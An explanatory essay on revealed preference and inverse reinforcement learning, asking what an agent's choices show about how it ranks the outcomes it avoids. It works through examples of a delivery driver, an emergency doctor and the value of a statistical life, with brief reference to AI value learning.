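# What an agent's choices reveal about how the outcomes it avoids rank against one another

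## What does a choice say about an agent's preferences?

Economists have long inferred what people want from what they do, a method called revealed preference. Computer scientists took up the same problem around 2000, partly hoping to give machines goals by letting them watch people. The method works well for outcomes an agent picks but less well for those it avoids, because an agent's choices may show little about which of two avoided outcomes it thinks is worse.

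Suppose a delivery driver's trip can end in one of three ways: the parcel arrives (A), she smashes it (B), or she hurts a pedestrian (C). A utility function assigns numbers to outcomes so that the agent prefers outcomes with higher numbers, and hers assigns 0 to A, −100 to B and −10,000 to C. If each minute of delay lowers her utility by 1, she would accept up to 100 minutes of delay to save the parcel and about a week to spare the pedestrian. An observer who sees only her steering and braking wants to recover the three utilities. The parcel arrives on nearly every trip, so B and C are avoided outcomes, meaning that she could have brought them about but chose something else.

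### From choices to a ranking

The method dates from 1938, when the economist Paul Samuelson set out to free the theory of consumer behaviour, in words that Alan Isaac quotes in his lecture notes, "from any vestigial traces of the utility concept". Economists of the time distrusted talk of mental states that nobody could observe, and choices at least happen in plain view. In the simplest version of the rule, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out, x counts as at least as good as y if the agent picks x from some menu that also contains y. A menu is the set of options open to the agent at the moment of choice. (Philosophers disagree about whether a preference is anything over and above such a pattern of choices.)

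Choosing A when B is available shows only that the agent considers A at least as good as B. If a driver delivers a parcel once when she could have thrown it out of the window, she may prefer delivering it or be indifferent. To establish a strict preference, the observer must also find that she never throws the parcel out when she could deliver it.

The rule yields a sensible ranking only if the choices are consistent. The usual test is the weak axiom of revealed preference: if an agent picks x from a menu containing y, then it picks y from a menu containing x only if it would be equally willing to pick x there. Daniel Hausman, a philosopher of economics, sketches the main theorem in *Rationality, Preferences, and Utility Theory* (2023). Under this theorem, choices that pass the test on every menu always fit some ranking that covers all the options and has no cycles. The ranking covers all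 the options because the agent must pick something from every two-item menu. To rule out cycles, suppose the agent ranks x at least as high as y, and y at least as high as z, and then offer it all three. If it would take z, the axiom implies that it would also take y, and if it would take y, it would also take x. So x is always among its picks, and x ranks at least as high as z. But the proof requires menus with every combination of options, including one with only B and C, which a competent driver almost never faces.

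It also matters whether the agent knew what her options were. Hausman's counterexample is Romeo, who finds Juliet apparently dead and takes poison. He could in fact still elope with her, so a literal reading of his choice ranks death above eloping. Similarly, the driver may mistake a plastic bag for a child and brake so hard that the parcel breaks. An observer who doesn't know what she thought she saw will conclude that she doesn't mind breaking the parcel.

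The same problem arises in applied work. Henderson and colleagues (2011) inferred how much Kenyan parents would pay to protect their children against diarrhoea from how much households would pay to protect their water sources. Hausman notes that this inference depends on what the parents believed about the causes of diarrhoea. He concludes that, in general, one cannot determine either beliefs or preferences from choice data without an assumption about the other.

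Preferences also have to stay the same while the observer collects choices. If the driver is careful with parcels on Monday but no longer cares about them by Friday, pooling the two days gives a ranking she never held, or no consistent ranking at all. With only a few observations, a change in preferences looks much the same as indifference. The driver also has to carry out the choice she means to make. If her foot slips off the brake, the crash is not evidence that she wanted to crash.

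The observer must also describe the options in a way that includes whatever matters to the agent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of Erna, a polite dinner guest. Offered the last apple in the basket or nothing, she takes nothing, but she would have taken the apple if there had also been an orange. Her choices violate the weak axiom only if "an apple" and "the last piece of fruit" count as the same option, and to Erna they do not. For the driver, the observer might need to separate "the parcel arrives" from "the parcel arrives after she ran a red light". But an observer who may split options at will can make any behaviour consistent, by declaring that x with y on the menu is a different option from x with z on the menu. The observer therefore needs some prior judgement, not drawn from the data, about which differences are worth caring about.

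### Order and size

If all these assumptions hold and the observer has a full ranking of A, B and C, that ranking is ordinal, meaning it shows which outcomes are worse but not how much worse. Hausman illustrates this with someone who lists her options on lined paper, with better ones in higher rows and ties in the same row, and then numbers the rows. She can use any numbers, as long as higher rows get higher ones. For the driver, 3, 2 and 1 would record the same order as 0, −100 and −10,000.

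Cardinal information is about how much worse one outcome is than another, relative to some other difference. The standard way to get it goes through gambles, and rests on a theorem that the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern proved in the 1940s. It concerns an agent that ranks lotteries over outcomes as well as the outcomes themselves, and it asks for the following:

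- The agent can compare any two lotteries, and its ranking contains no circles.
- No outcome is so bad that the agent would refuse even the tiniest chance of it for the sake of something it prefers.
- Only the final chances matter to the agent, so a lottery with lotteries as prizes is worth the same as the single lottery it boils down to.
- If two lotteries differ in one prize only, the agent prefers the lottery with the better prize.

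Given these conditions, each outcome can be given a number, its utility, so that the agent always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility, which is the average of the utilities weighted by their probabilities. The agent's preferences between lotteries determine these numbers except for the zero point and the size of the unit, as with Celsius and Fahrenheit. If U is one such utility function, the functions that work are exactly those of the form aU + b, where a is any positive number and b is any number.

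For the driver, some chance q of hurting a pedestrian, with the parcel otherwise arriving, is exactly as bad as certainly smashing the parcel. Then −100 = (1 − q) × 0 + q × (−10,000), so q is 1%. This equals the drop from A to B (100) divided by the drop from A to C (10,000). Changing the zero point adds the same b to every number, which cancels in the subtraction that gives each drop. Changing the unit multiplies both drops by the same a, which cancels in the division. Other renumberings that keep the order change the ratio.

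| Numbers for A, B, C | What has changed | Chance of C as bad as a certain B |
|---|---|---|
| 0, −100, −10,000 | nothing | 1% |
| 100, 99, 0 | zero point and unit | 1% |
| 3, 2, 1 | everything except the order | 50% |
| 0, −9,900, −10,000 | everything except the order | 99% |

In both rows, the drop from A (the successful delivery) to C (hurting a pedestrian) is a hundred times the drop from A to B (smashing a parcel). The ratio between the numbers for B and C changes, because they are −100 and −10,000 in the first row but 99 and 0 in the second. That ratio therefore can't show that hurting a pedestrian is a hundred times as bad as smashing a parcel. A statement about how much worse C is than B always needs a third outcome to measure against, which here is A.

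*Pinpointing Utility*, a 2013 essay on the forum LessWrong, makes the same point by arguing that only a ratio between two utility differences is a usable number. It also uses such ratios to show that preferences about some gambles constrain preferences about others. Someone who is indifferent between a tasty sandwich and a 1 in 500 chance of being a whale for a day, and also between the sandwich and a 30% chance of sun instead of rain, has to value guaranteed sun instead of rain as much as a 1 in 150 chance of being a whale for a day. For the driver, a minute's delay is as bad as a 1 in 100 chance of smashing the parcel, and a smashed parcel is as bad as a 1 in 100 chance of hurting someone, so she would accept up to a minute's delay, but no more, to remove a 1 in 10,000 chance of hurting someone.

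### Choices that follow one another

A delivery is really thousands of small choices, each of which affects what the driver can do next. The usual model for this is the Markov decision process, which Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe as the common framework of the economists and the computer scientists who study the problem. It consists of:

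- a set of states, such as the van's position and speed and how far away the nearest pedestrian is;
- a set of actions, such as braking or turning left;
- probabilities for the next state, given the current state and action, so that braking on a wet road sometimes ends in a skid;
- a reward function r, which attaches a number to each step;
- a discount factor β between 0 and 1, which makes later rewards count for less.

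In the model, the agent maximises the expected value of r(s₀, a₀) + β r(s₁, a₁) + β² r(s₂, a₂) + …, where s is the state and a the action at each step. The driver's rewards might be −1 for every minute on the road, −100 when the parcel breaks and −10,000 when she hits someone. A policy is a rule that gives her action, or the probability of each action, in every state, including states that never come up.

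Reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, uses trial and error to find a good policy for a given reward function. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), which Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell introduced in 2000, uses observed behaviour to infer a reward function that would explain it. Economists had been working on much the same problem, which they called dynamic discrete choice, since the 1980s.

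There are two reasons to infer an agent's reward instead of just copying its behaviour. First, for many tasks nobody knows what reward to write down. Chess is easy (1 for a win, −1 for a loss, 0 for a draw), but there is no obvious formula for scrambling an egg. Second, preferences may carry over when circumstances change, whereas copied behaviour becomes a poor guide. Denmark has long taxed new cars very heavily, with little variation over the years, so past behaviour alone gives little idea of what a lower tax would do. Gillingham and colleagues (2022) estimated Danish car owners' preferences and used them to compute how owners would respond to tax rates the country had never tried. The largest published application of IRL that Rawat and Rust know of is in Google Maps. Barnes and colleagues (2024) fitted a model with 360 million parameters to 110 million trips to learn how travellers trade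 off factors such as traffic, distance, hills and scenery. The resulting recommendations improved route quality by 16 to 24%. Travellers regularly accept some amount of each of these factors, which makes the trade-offs much easier to learn than the driver's attitude to hitting people.

### What more data can fix

The observer might fail to recover the driver's numbers for two reasons. The first is a shortage of data. An observer who has only watched her in July can't be expected to guess well how she drives on ice, but a winter of watching will fix that. The second kind of failure remains however long the observer watches. Someone who records the sum of two numbers a million times will know the sum exactly but be no closer to knowing either number.

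Econometricians call a quantity identified if unlimited data would determine it uniquely. The driver's reward function would be identified if only one reward function could have produced her policy, observed in full and without noise. Rawat and Rust report that, without further restrictions, more than one could have. This is unsurprising because, with 1,000 states and three actions in each, the reward function contains 3,000 numbers, while the policy has only 2,000 free ones, since the three probabilities in each state have to sum to one. The reward is then at best partially identified, meaning the data narrow it down to a feasible set, which contains every reward function that fits the behaviour equally well.

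Some of this ignorance is harmless. Nobody can identify the zero point of the driver's utilities, but no choice she could make depends on it. Ignorance is a problem when the feasible set contains utility functions that differ on something we want to know.

Researchers usually narrow the set of possible explanations by making an assumption about beliefs or rewards. Anderson and colleagues (2025) assumed that professional tennis players want to win the game they are serving in, and used the direction of their serves to infer what the players believed about their chances. More often, economists assume that people's beliefs match the true probabilities and infer rewards from behaviour. Sometimes they fix the reward of one action in each state. Rawat and Rust warn that if those fixed values are wrong, the estimated rewards will be wrong too, even though the model still fits the observed behaviour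 perfectly.

People hope machines could learn human values in this way largely because those values are so hard to write down. In *What is ambitious value learning?* (2018), the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah describes the idea as learning a utility function that captures what people care about from their behaviour, then having an AI maximise it. The AI could then achieve what people care about better than they do themselves, instead of merely imitating them. Shah assumes unlimited computing power and data, including observations of what a person given false memories would do in any simulated situation. These assumptions remove any shortage of data, but they don't help with quantities that even a person's complete policy would fail to identify.

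## Does always obtaining the best outcome show how the others rank?

Suppose the driver can decide how each trip ends, with no risk and no mistakes. On every trip she delivers the parcel (A) when she could have smashed it (B) or hurt a pedestrian (C). An observer could watch any number of these trips without learning whether she thinks B or C is worse.

If an agent always chooses A over B and C, her choices show only that she considers A at least as good as each of them. To learn that she considers B at least as good as C, an observer would have to see her choose B when she could have had C. She never chooses either, so her choices don't show how she ranks them against each other.

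The driver doesn't need to compare B and C to get the outcome she likes best. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a person choosing one of five objects who knows that she prefers the first to each of the others. She can take it without ranking the other four. The driver does rank B and C, but her choices on an ordinary trip don't depend on that ranking.

### A driver with the opposite values

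Now imagine a second driver whose utilities for B and C are swapped. She assigns 0 to A, −10,000 to B and −100 to C, so she would rather run someone over than break a parcel. This is what each driver would choose:

| Menu | Original driver (0, −100, −10,000) | Swapped driver (0, −10,000, −100) |
|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | A | A |
| A, B | A | A |
| A, C | A | A |
| B, C | B | C |

Most people would be horrified by the second driver, but her delivery record is the same as the first driver's. A million more trips wouldn't tell them apart, because both take A whenever they can. Their choices differ only on the last menu, where A isn't available.

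*Revealed Convex Preference* (2026) describes a test that the economist Hal Varian proposed in 1982 for goods that a shopper has never bought. We add an imaginary purchase to the data and check whether the whole set is still consistent. The driver's record stays consistent whether we add an imaginary choice of B or of C from the menu {B, C}. In *Revealed Convex Preference*, x is identified as preferred to y only if every preference that the model allows and that fits the data ranks x above y. By that standard, the driver's preference between B and C is not identified.

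Even without watching a delivery driver at work, anyone would bet that she minds hurting a pedestrian more than damaging a parcel, because of what we know about people in general. Economists often build such knowledge into the model. For example, *Preference Identification* (2018) assumes that the person's preferences respect some ranking fixed in advance, such as that more of every good is better. An observer could likewise assume that hurting two pedestrians is worse than hurting one, which would rank two avoided outcomes without any data. But to rank hurting a pedestrian against damaging a parcel this way, the observer would have to assume what the data were supposed to show.

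### How many rankings fit

The number of possible rankings grows quickly with the number of outcomes. If an agent can choose among n outcomes and always takes the same one, that outcome ranks first and the other n − 1 can follow in any order. There are (n − 1)! = (n − 1) × (n − 2) × … × 1 such orders, which is 2 for three outcomes, 24 for five and 362,880 for ten. Allowing ties would add more. Every one of these orders fits the agent's choices, because we can assign 0 to the favourite and −1, −2, −3 and so on to the rest in any order, and the favourite will have the highest number on every menu that includes it.

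Ten outcomes have 3,628,800 possible strict rankings, and learning the favourite rules out nine in ten of them. It also lets the observer predict the choice from any menu that includes the favourite, which is 511 of the 1,013 possible menus of two or more options. Knowing the favourite doesn't help predict the choice from the other 502.

The same problem arises with records more varied than the driver's. *Directional Revision under Two-Horizon Deliberation* (Ertemel, 2026), a paper about how people's choices change when they think harder about some of the consequences, uses a standard result about incomplete rankings. If consistent data leave two outcomes unordered, some complete ranking that fits the data puts the first one higher, and another puts the second one higher. Suppose the data don't rank B and C. Adding "C is better than B" could cause a contradiction only if the data already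 implied that B is better than C, for example by ranking B above D and D above C, which would mean they had ranked B and C already. So the data single out one complete ranking only if they already order every pair.

We could infer much more about an agent's ranking if it also identified the outcome it liked least. *On the Dimension of the Best-Worst Choice Polytope* (2026) notes that with three options, the best and the worst together fix the whole ranking. With four, according to *A Representation Theorem for Finite Best-Worst Random Utility Models* (2020), knowing both determines the best option on 9 of the 11 possible menus of two or more options, compared with 7 if we know only the best. A researcher can ask people to name the worst option, but someone delivering parcels has no reason to identify it.

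### A ceiling but no floor

If A has utility 0, the driver's record shows that B and C are both below 0, but not how far below. Smashing a parcel could have a utility of −1 or minus a billion, and so could hurting a pedestrian.

To get a lower bound on B, the observer needs to see the driver choose B over something else. Suppose the good road is closed one day. She can arrive four hours late, or arrive on time by a track so rough that the parcel will certainly break. She would lose 240 units of utility from the delay, at one per minute, and 100 from the broken parcel, so she takes the track. The observer now knows that breaking the parcel is no worse than a four-hour delay. On another day the only quick route is through a crowd, where she would certainly hurt someone, and she accepts a four-hour delay instead. So hurting someone is at least as bad as a four-hour delay, and therefore at least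 as bad as breaking the parcel.

In this example, the observer ranked B and C without ever seeing her choose between them. Border (2012), in *Introductory Notes on Preference and Rational Choice*, calls this indirect revealed preference. An outcome x is indirectly revealed preferred to y if a chain of choices leads from x to y. Such a chain has to begin with a choice of x, so if an agent never chooses an outcome when an alternative is available, no chain can show that outcome to be at least as good as any other.

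### Why good drivers rarely have to choose

The most direct way to learn how the driver ranks B and C is to offer her those two without A. Suppose she is doing 50 km/h when a child steps into the road ten metres ahead. With a one-second reaction time, she needs about 28 metres to stop, so she can only hit the child or swerve into a wall and break the parcel. Her choice shows which she thinks is worse.

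A good driver would have seen the child walking towards the kerb and slowed to 20 km/h, a speed from which she can stop in about 8 metres. She would have stopped, waited for the child to cross and delivered the parcel. Both the original and the swapped driver would have slowed down, because both want to keep A available. The better an agent is at getting what it wants, the less often it has to choose among the outcomes it doesn't want, and the less an observer learns about how it ranks them.

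Developers of self-driving cars face a related shortage of data. In *SAFER*, Qu, Huang and colleagues (2026) point out that logs of competent driving rarely contain failures, and that an expert who never makes mistakes can't show how to recover from one. So they created dangerous situations in a simulator, either by letting partly trained AI agents drive or by using a script to disturb the car's controls. At every moment, they recorded what an expert driver, itself a trained program, would have done.

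This gave them the examples of recovery they wanted, but it would give much less information about how the expert ranks different crashes. As long as the car can still recover, the expert's advice only shows how to get back to a good outcome. To learn which crash the expert considers worse, we would need its advice for the last moments before a crash, when every option left is bad.

### Histories and policies

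Qu and colleagues collected the expert's responses to situations it would rarely have got into by itself. These responses are part of its policy but not its history. The driver's history is the situations she has been in and what she did in them. Her policy also covers situations that have never come up, such as having ten metres left to stop at 50 km/h. Two drivers can have the same spotless history even though one would swerve into the wall and the other would hit the child.

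If the observer knew what the driver would choose from every menu, she could easily work out the driver's ranking. Border remarks that social scientists never observe choices from every menu, but notes that menus of two and three options are enough to guarantee that consistent choices fit a ranking. For ten outcomes, that still means 45 pairs and 120 triples. An agent that always keeps its favourite available will meet at most 9 of the 45 pairs, because the other 36 don't include the favourite.

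Knowing the whole policy is also not enough unless the agent would choose well in situations it never reaches. Suppose the driver chooses a complete plan before leaving the depot. Every plan that ends in A is equally good from there, whatever it says about the last moments before a crash. She might have written "hit the pedestrian" for those moments without thinking, since she knew she would never reach them. To learn anything from that part of the plan, the observer has to assume that her plan is the best one from every situation, including those she would never get into. Border mentions economic models in which a person chooses one detailed plan for an entire life. That choice is a single observation, and Border comments that "almost nothing useful can be inferred from it".

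### The toy coherence theorem

In the LessWrong post *A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem*, Wentworth and Lorell (2024) assume a policy that is best from every situation. They wanted to know which policies can't be the best way to pursue any goal, but their proof also shows which outcomes a policy leaves unranked.

In their model, an agent moves from state to state in a fixed number of steps. It always knows which state it is in, and each action leads to exactly one next state. Only the final state has value of its own. They exclude the goal under which all final states are equally good, because every policy would then be equally good.

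To find the best policy, one works backwards from the final states. Each earlier state is worth as much as the best state the agent can reach next. In symbols, V(s, t) = max V(s′, t + 1), where s is the agent's state at step t and the maximum runs over the states s′ that it can reach at step t + 1. A policy is optimal if it always moves to a state with the highest value among those it can reach next.

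Suppose the driver can smash the parcel only on the main road and hurt a pedestrian only in the back lane.

| Where she is | Where she can go next | Where she goes |
|---|---|---|
| Depot | main road, back lane | main road |
| Main road | A, B | A |
| Back lane | A, C | A |

With her original utilities, the main road is worth the larger of 0 and −100, which is 0. The back lane is worth the larger of 0 and −10,000, also 0, so the depot is worth 0 too. If we swap the utilities of B and C, all three places are still worth 0, because the worse option doesn't affect the maximum. Her policy is optimal either way. The observer knows the whole policy, including what she would do in the lane she never takes, but still can't rank B and C.

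Suppose there is also an icy shortcut from the depot, on which the van can only hit a wall (B) or a pedestrian (C). The original driver would hit the wall and the swapped driver would hit the pedestrian, and the shortcut is worth −100 to each of them. Neither takes it, so their histories will never differ, even though their policies on the ice do.

The main part of the proof deals with inconsistent choices. Suppose the driver can leave the parcel at the front door or on the back porch, and can reach both from either road. She uses the front door when she comes by the main road and the porch when she comes by the lane. If her policy is optimal, the first choice means that the front door is at least as good as the porch, and the second means that the porch is at least as good as the front door, so the two must have the same value.

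The same reasoning works for choices made earlier in the trip. If the agent chooses inconsistently between two states halfway through, those states must have equal value, and so must the final states that its policy leads to from each of them. If X must equal Y and Y must equal Z, then X must equal Z, so these equalities can link all the final states together. In that case, the policy can't be optimal for any goal on which some final states are better than others. Wentworth and Lorell give the example of an agent that could move from any state to any other but always stays where it is. Whichever state it is in must be one of the best, so all the states must be equally good.

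It remains to show that every other policy is optimal for some goal that does distinguish between final states. Wentworth and Lorell group together the final states that must have equal value. If the agent ever takes a state in one group when it could have had a state in another, the group it chose from ranks higher. If it never does this for two groups, there is "no constraint" between them. The rankings can't run in a circle, because that would be another inconsistency and the groups would already have merged. One can therefore list the groups in an order that agrees with every ranking and use each group's position in the list as its value.

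One such list is enough to prove the theorem, but there may be many, and they can differ in how they order any two groups with no constraint between them. On the driver's map, with or without the front door and the porch, the proof doesn't determine whether B or C should come last. More generally, if an agent could reach A from every earlier state and always does, then there are no constraints among the other n − 1 final states, and all (n − 1)! orders are allowed again.

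Wentworth and Lorell call the theorem a toy mainly because it leaves out uncertainty. They think it would be easy to allow actions with random outcomes, but the proof breaks down if the agent isn't sure which state it is in. They expect the theorem to survive small departures from optimal behaviour, in which case an inconsistent choice would show that two values are close instead of equal. The theorem also depends on only the final state having value. If every step could have its own reward, one could make any policy optimal by rewarding whatever the agent does at each step. According to a reply in the comments, a few rewards along the way would not be a problem, provided that most steps have none.

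In the same discussion, readers pointed out that the theorem constrains choices only if different routes can lead to the same state. If the observer counts "front door, by the main road" and "front door, by the lane" as different outcomes, the driver's choices are no longer inconsistent, much as Erna's weren't once the last apple counted as a different option from an ordinary one. Describing outcomes this finely also leaves more of them unranked. On the driver's map, her choices showed that she prefers a delivery to a smashed parcel. If a delivery by the back lane counts as a separate outcome, her choices no longer show that she prefers it to smashing the parcel on the main road, because she picks neither when both are available.

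## What do choices under risk reveal about how bad an outcome is?

In the examples so far, the driver could decide how each trip ended, but real drivers can only change the odds. If she passes a school at 50 km/h instead of 30, she will still nearly always deliver the parcel without incident, but she is slightly more likely to hurt someone. The time she gives up to lower that chance shows how bad she thinks hurting someone would be, even if she never hurts anyone.

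### The price of a precaution

Suppose a precaution takes k minutes and lowers the chance of a bad outcome by d, and the parcel arrives safely whenever the bad outcome doesn't happen. If the bad outcome is as bad as L minutes of delay, the precaution is worth d × L minutes to her. She accepts it only if d × L is at least k, so accepting shows that L is at least k/d, and refusing shows that L is at most k/d. This reasoning relies on the conditions of von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem, because it treats a 1 in 1,000 chance of a loss as exactly a thousandth as bad as the loss.

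| Precaution | Her choice | What it shows |
|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes to cut the chance of C by 0.001 | accepts | C is at least as bad as 5,000 minutes of delay |
| 20 minutes to cut the chance of C by 0.001 | refuses | C is at most as bad as 20,000 minutes |
| 2 minutes to cut the chance of B by 0.05 | accepts | B is at least as bad as 40 minutes |
| 10 minutes to cut the chance of B by 0.05 | refuses | B is at most as bad as 200 minutes |

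Hurting a pedestrian (C) is therefore between 25 times (5,000/200) and 500 times (20,000/40) as bad to her as smashing the parcel (B). The true figure is 100. She could make all four choices on trips that end in a perfect delivery.

The swapped driver, who minds a broken parcel more than an injured pedestrian, would refuse to spend even the 5 minutes to cut the chance of C by 0.001, because that reduction is worth only a tenth of a minute to her. She would spend up to 500 minutes to cut the chance of B by 0.05. An observer can tell the two drivers apart from how they drive, though not from where their trips end alone.

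More offers narrow the range. If the original driver also accepts 8 minutes and refuses 12 for the same cut in the chance of C, and accepts 4 and refuses 6 for the same cut in the chance of B, then C is between 67 and 150 times as bad as B. To rank the two outcomes, an observer only needs to know that the driver accepts 5 minutes to make C less likely and refuses 10 to make B less likely, because C is then at least 5,000 and B at most 200.

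This assumes that every minute of delay is equally bad. If the twentieth minute is much worse than the first, because the customer goes out, the observer has to allow for that before dividing.

### Precautions that leave the ranking open

Suppose the driver accepts every precaution the observer sees her consider. She spends 5 minutes to cut the chance of C by 0.001 and 2 minutes to cut the chance of B by 0.05. Then C is at least as bad as losing 5,000 minutes and B is at least as bad as losing 40, but B could still be as bad as losing a million. The observer has lowered the upper bound on both utilities but still has no lower bound on either.

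This happens when precautions take little time, money or effort, or when the agent is very careful. To put an upper bound on how bad an outcome is, an observer has to see the agent knowingly risk it to save time, money or effort. People often take such risks of breaking parcels, and also of injuring pedestrians. For example, anyone who drives to the shops instead of walking accepts a small chance of running someone over.

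A precaution against both outcomes at once causes a different problem. Suppose driving more slowly takes 4 extra minutes, and cuts the chance of B by 0.05 and the chance of C by 0.001. If the driver slows down, the observer learns only that

0.05 × (loss from B) + 0.001 × (loss from C) ≥ 4.

Slowing down is consistent with ranking either a broken parcel or an injured person as the worse outcome. Someone who didn't mind hurting people at all would still slow down if they considered a broken parcel as bad as 80 minutes of delay. A person who didn't care about parcels would also slow down if they considered hurting someone as bad as 4,000 minutes of delay.

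Watching her choose between many different speeds may not help. If slowing down always cuts the two risks in the same proportion, an observer can learn at most the total of 50 times the loss from B plus the loss from C, which for this driver is 50 × 100 + 10,000 = 15,000. Another driver, for whom B is as bad as 295 minutes and C as bad as 250, also has a total of 15,000. She would always choose the same speed as the first driver, although she would rather hit a pedestrian than break a parcel. To tell them apart, the observer needs a precaution that affects the two risks in different proportions, such as padding the box, which protects only the parcel, or a detour around the school, which protects mainly the children.

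### Inverse decision theory

Doctors often have to act before they know what is wrong with a patient. *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning* (Laidlaw and Russell, 2021) analyses how much an observer can learn about a person's values from many yes-or-no decisions made under this kind of uncertainty. The paper's subject, inverse decision theory, began with work on medical treatment in the 2000s.

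The main example is an emergency doctor who must decide whether to treat someone for a heart attack. She could treat a patient who isn't having a heart attack (a false positive) or fail to treat one who is (a false negative). She wants to avoid both mistakes, and the observer wants to know which she thinks is worse and by how much.

There are four possible results, since she may or may not treat and the patient may or may not be having a heart attack. Each has a loss, which measures how bad it is. Let a be the extra loss from treating a healthy patient instead of sending him home, and b the extra loss from sending home a patient with a heart attack instead of treating him. Laidlaw and Russell show that the four losses affect her decisions only through the number c = a/(a + b). After rescaling, a false positive has a loss of c and a false negative has a loss of 1 − c. If missing a heart attack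 is nine times as bad as treating someone needlessly, c is 0.1.

Suppose the doctor thinks there is a probability q that the patient is having a heart attack. If she treats him, she is wrong with probability 1 − q, so her expected loss is c(1 − q). If she doesn't, her expected loss is (1 − c)q. Treating is at least as good when c(1 − q) ≤ (1 − c)q, which simplifies to q ≥ c. So the best rule is to treat every patient whose probability is at least c, and an observer can find c from the probability at which she starts to treat. If she treats a patient at 15% and sends one home at 8%, then c lies between 0.08 and 0.15, and missing a heart attack is between about 6 and 11.5 times as bad to her as treating someone needlessly.

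The doctor's choice shows how she compares the harm that each mistake adds. It doesn't show whether she thinks a promptly treated heart attack is worse than a needless treatment. She can't control who has a heart attack, so her view on that question never affects what she does.

### Why clear cases reveal nothing

If a perfect test told the doctor who was having a heart attack, she would treat exactly those patients whatever her value of c. Laidlaw and Russell also give the example of a traveller who may be carrying a dangerous disease. If a perfect test comes back negative, nobody would quarantine him, so the decision doesn't reveal how officials weigh public health against personal freedom. If he has some symptoms and no test result, officials with different values may decide differently.

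They prove that for any method of estimating c from clear cases, there is some value of c for which the estimate will be off by 0.2 or more at least half the time, however many decisions the method uses. The same problem arose when the driver could choose a safe delivery whatever she thought of B and C.

With uncertain cases, the observer mainly needs enough of them near the threshold. Laidlaw and Russell show that one can estimate c to within ε, with a probability of at least 1 − δ of succeeding, from

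m ≥ ln(2/δ) / (pε)

decisions, where p measures how common cases close to the threshold are. The proof is short. If the observer sees one patient whose probability is just above c and another whose probability is just below it, any threshold that fits both decisions must be close to c. The formula gives the number of decisions needed to make it likely that both kinds of patient turn up. No method can improve on it by more than a constant factor.

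Suppose the patients' probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so that p is 1. Estimating c to within 0.01 with 95% confidence then takes 369 decisions. If patients near the threshold are ten times rarer, it takes 3,689 decisions.

An error of 0.01 is small if c is 0.1, but too large if one mistake is vastly worse than the other. If missing a heart attack is 999 times as bad as treating needlessly, c is 0.001. An estimate of c that could be off by 0.01 is then consistent with the miss being only 90 times as bad, or a million times as bad. Estimating c to within a tenth of its value, or 0.0001, takes about 37,000 decisions if the cases are still evenly spread. The more one mistake outweighs the other in someone's values, the harder it is to measure those values this way, unless cases near the threshold are unusually common.

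### Doctors who ignore some of the evidence

Real doctors don't use all the information they have. To allow for this, Laidlaw and Russell assume that the doctor picks the best rule from a limited set. For example, she might look only at blood pressure and heart rate. If the observer knows this, he can work out the probability of a heart attack from those two measurements alone, and the doctor's threshold on that probability is again c. The same formula gives the number of decisions he needs. The main technical condition is that raising c never turns a decision not to treat into a decision to treat.

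Recovering c is harder if the observer doesn't know which measurements the decision-maker ignores. A doctor who sends home a patient with an alarming heart trace might not much mind missing heart attacks, or might not have looked at the trace. Laidlaw and Russell show that an observer can still recover c if the possible decision rules satisfy a further smoothness condition, but the number of decisions needed grows with 1/ε² instead of 1/ε, so halving the error takes about four times as many decisions instead of twice as many. They also give an example where the smoothness condition fails and no observer can recover c.

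How much the observer can learn about c depends heavily on what kind of mistake he allows for. If he assumes only that the doctor's rule is nearly as good as the best one, without specifying how it falls short, even unlimited data won't determine c, because a rule that is slightly wrong for one value of c may be exactly right for another.

The same method can check whether a doctor treats different groups of patients by the same standard. An observer could estimate c separately for patients with and without insurance and see whether the doctor needs more evidence before treating the uninsured. Laidlaw and Russell don't apply any of this to real decisions, and they assume that both the doctor and the observer know the true probabilities.

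### Choosing the cases

An observer who can choose the cases learns much faster. In *Cooperative Inverse Decision Theory for Uncertain Preferences* (Robertson, Zhang and Koyejo, 2023), a computer picks each patient to show the doctor, starting with one who has a 50% probability of disease. If the doctor would treat him, her threshold is at most 50%, so the computer next picks a patient with a 25% probability. Each answer halves the range of possible thresholds. If her answers are always accurate, six are enough to find c to within 0.01, compared with 369 decisions about patients who arrive at random. Getting within 0.0001 takes 13 answers instead of about 37,000.

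When the doctor sometimes gives the wrong answer, the computer asks her about several similar patients and takes the majority answer before moving on. This takes longer, especially near the threshold, where her answers are least consistent.

Robertson and colleagues tried the method on a set of 569 breast cancer cases, using simulated decision-makers who looked at only some of the 30 available measurements. For those who used 15 measurements, the average error was 0.063 after 15 examples and 0.046 after 30, compared with 0.176 and 0.174 when the examples came in no particular order. They didn't test the method on real people. The method also needs suitable cases to exist, and someone who only watches a driver can't control how far away a child is when stepping into the road.

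### The value of a statistical life

Governments use k/d to decide how much to spend on safety. The value of a statistical life is what people will pay for a small reduction in their risk of death, divided by the size of the reduction. *How the US Environmental Protection Agency Got It Wrong About Monetizing Benefits* (Hubbell and Krupnick, 2026) gives the example of people who pay $10 on average to lower their risk by 1 in 100,000, or $1 million per death prevented. Economists look for such payments in what people spend on safer cars and bicycle helmets, and in the extra pay workers demand for dangerous jobs.

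A worker who takes a dangerous job for more money has in effect refused a precaution. Neri writes in *Labor & Personnel Economics* that studies typically find that a job with a 0.001 higher chance of fatal injury pays $7,600 more a year in 2007 dollars, though estimates vary widely. A worker who takes that job values the extra safety at no more than $7,600, or $7.6 million per statistical life, while one who turns it down values the safety at least that much. Because some people take such jobs and others don't, economists get both upper and lower bounds, even though almost nobody in either group wants to die.

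The $7.6 million figure describes how a worker trades small risks of death against sums of money that don't change her life much. It doesn't mean she would agree to be killed for $7.6 million, since she would not be alive to use it.

The US Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021) now values a statistical life at $14.2 million for analyses with 2025 as the base year, up from $9.1 million for 2012. The increase comes from rising prices and real incomes. By this standard, a new barrier that should prevent one death is worth building if it costs less than $14.2 million, even without counting the injuries it prevents.

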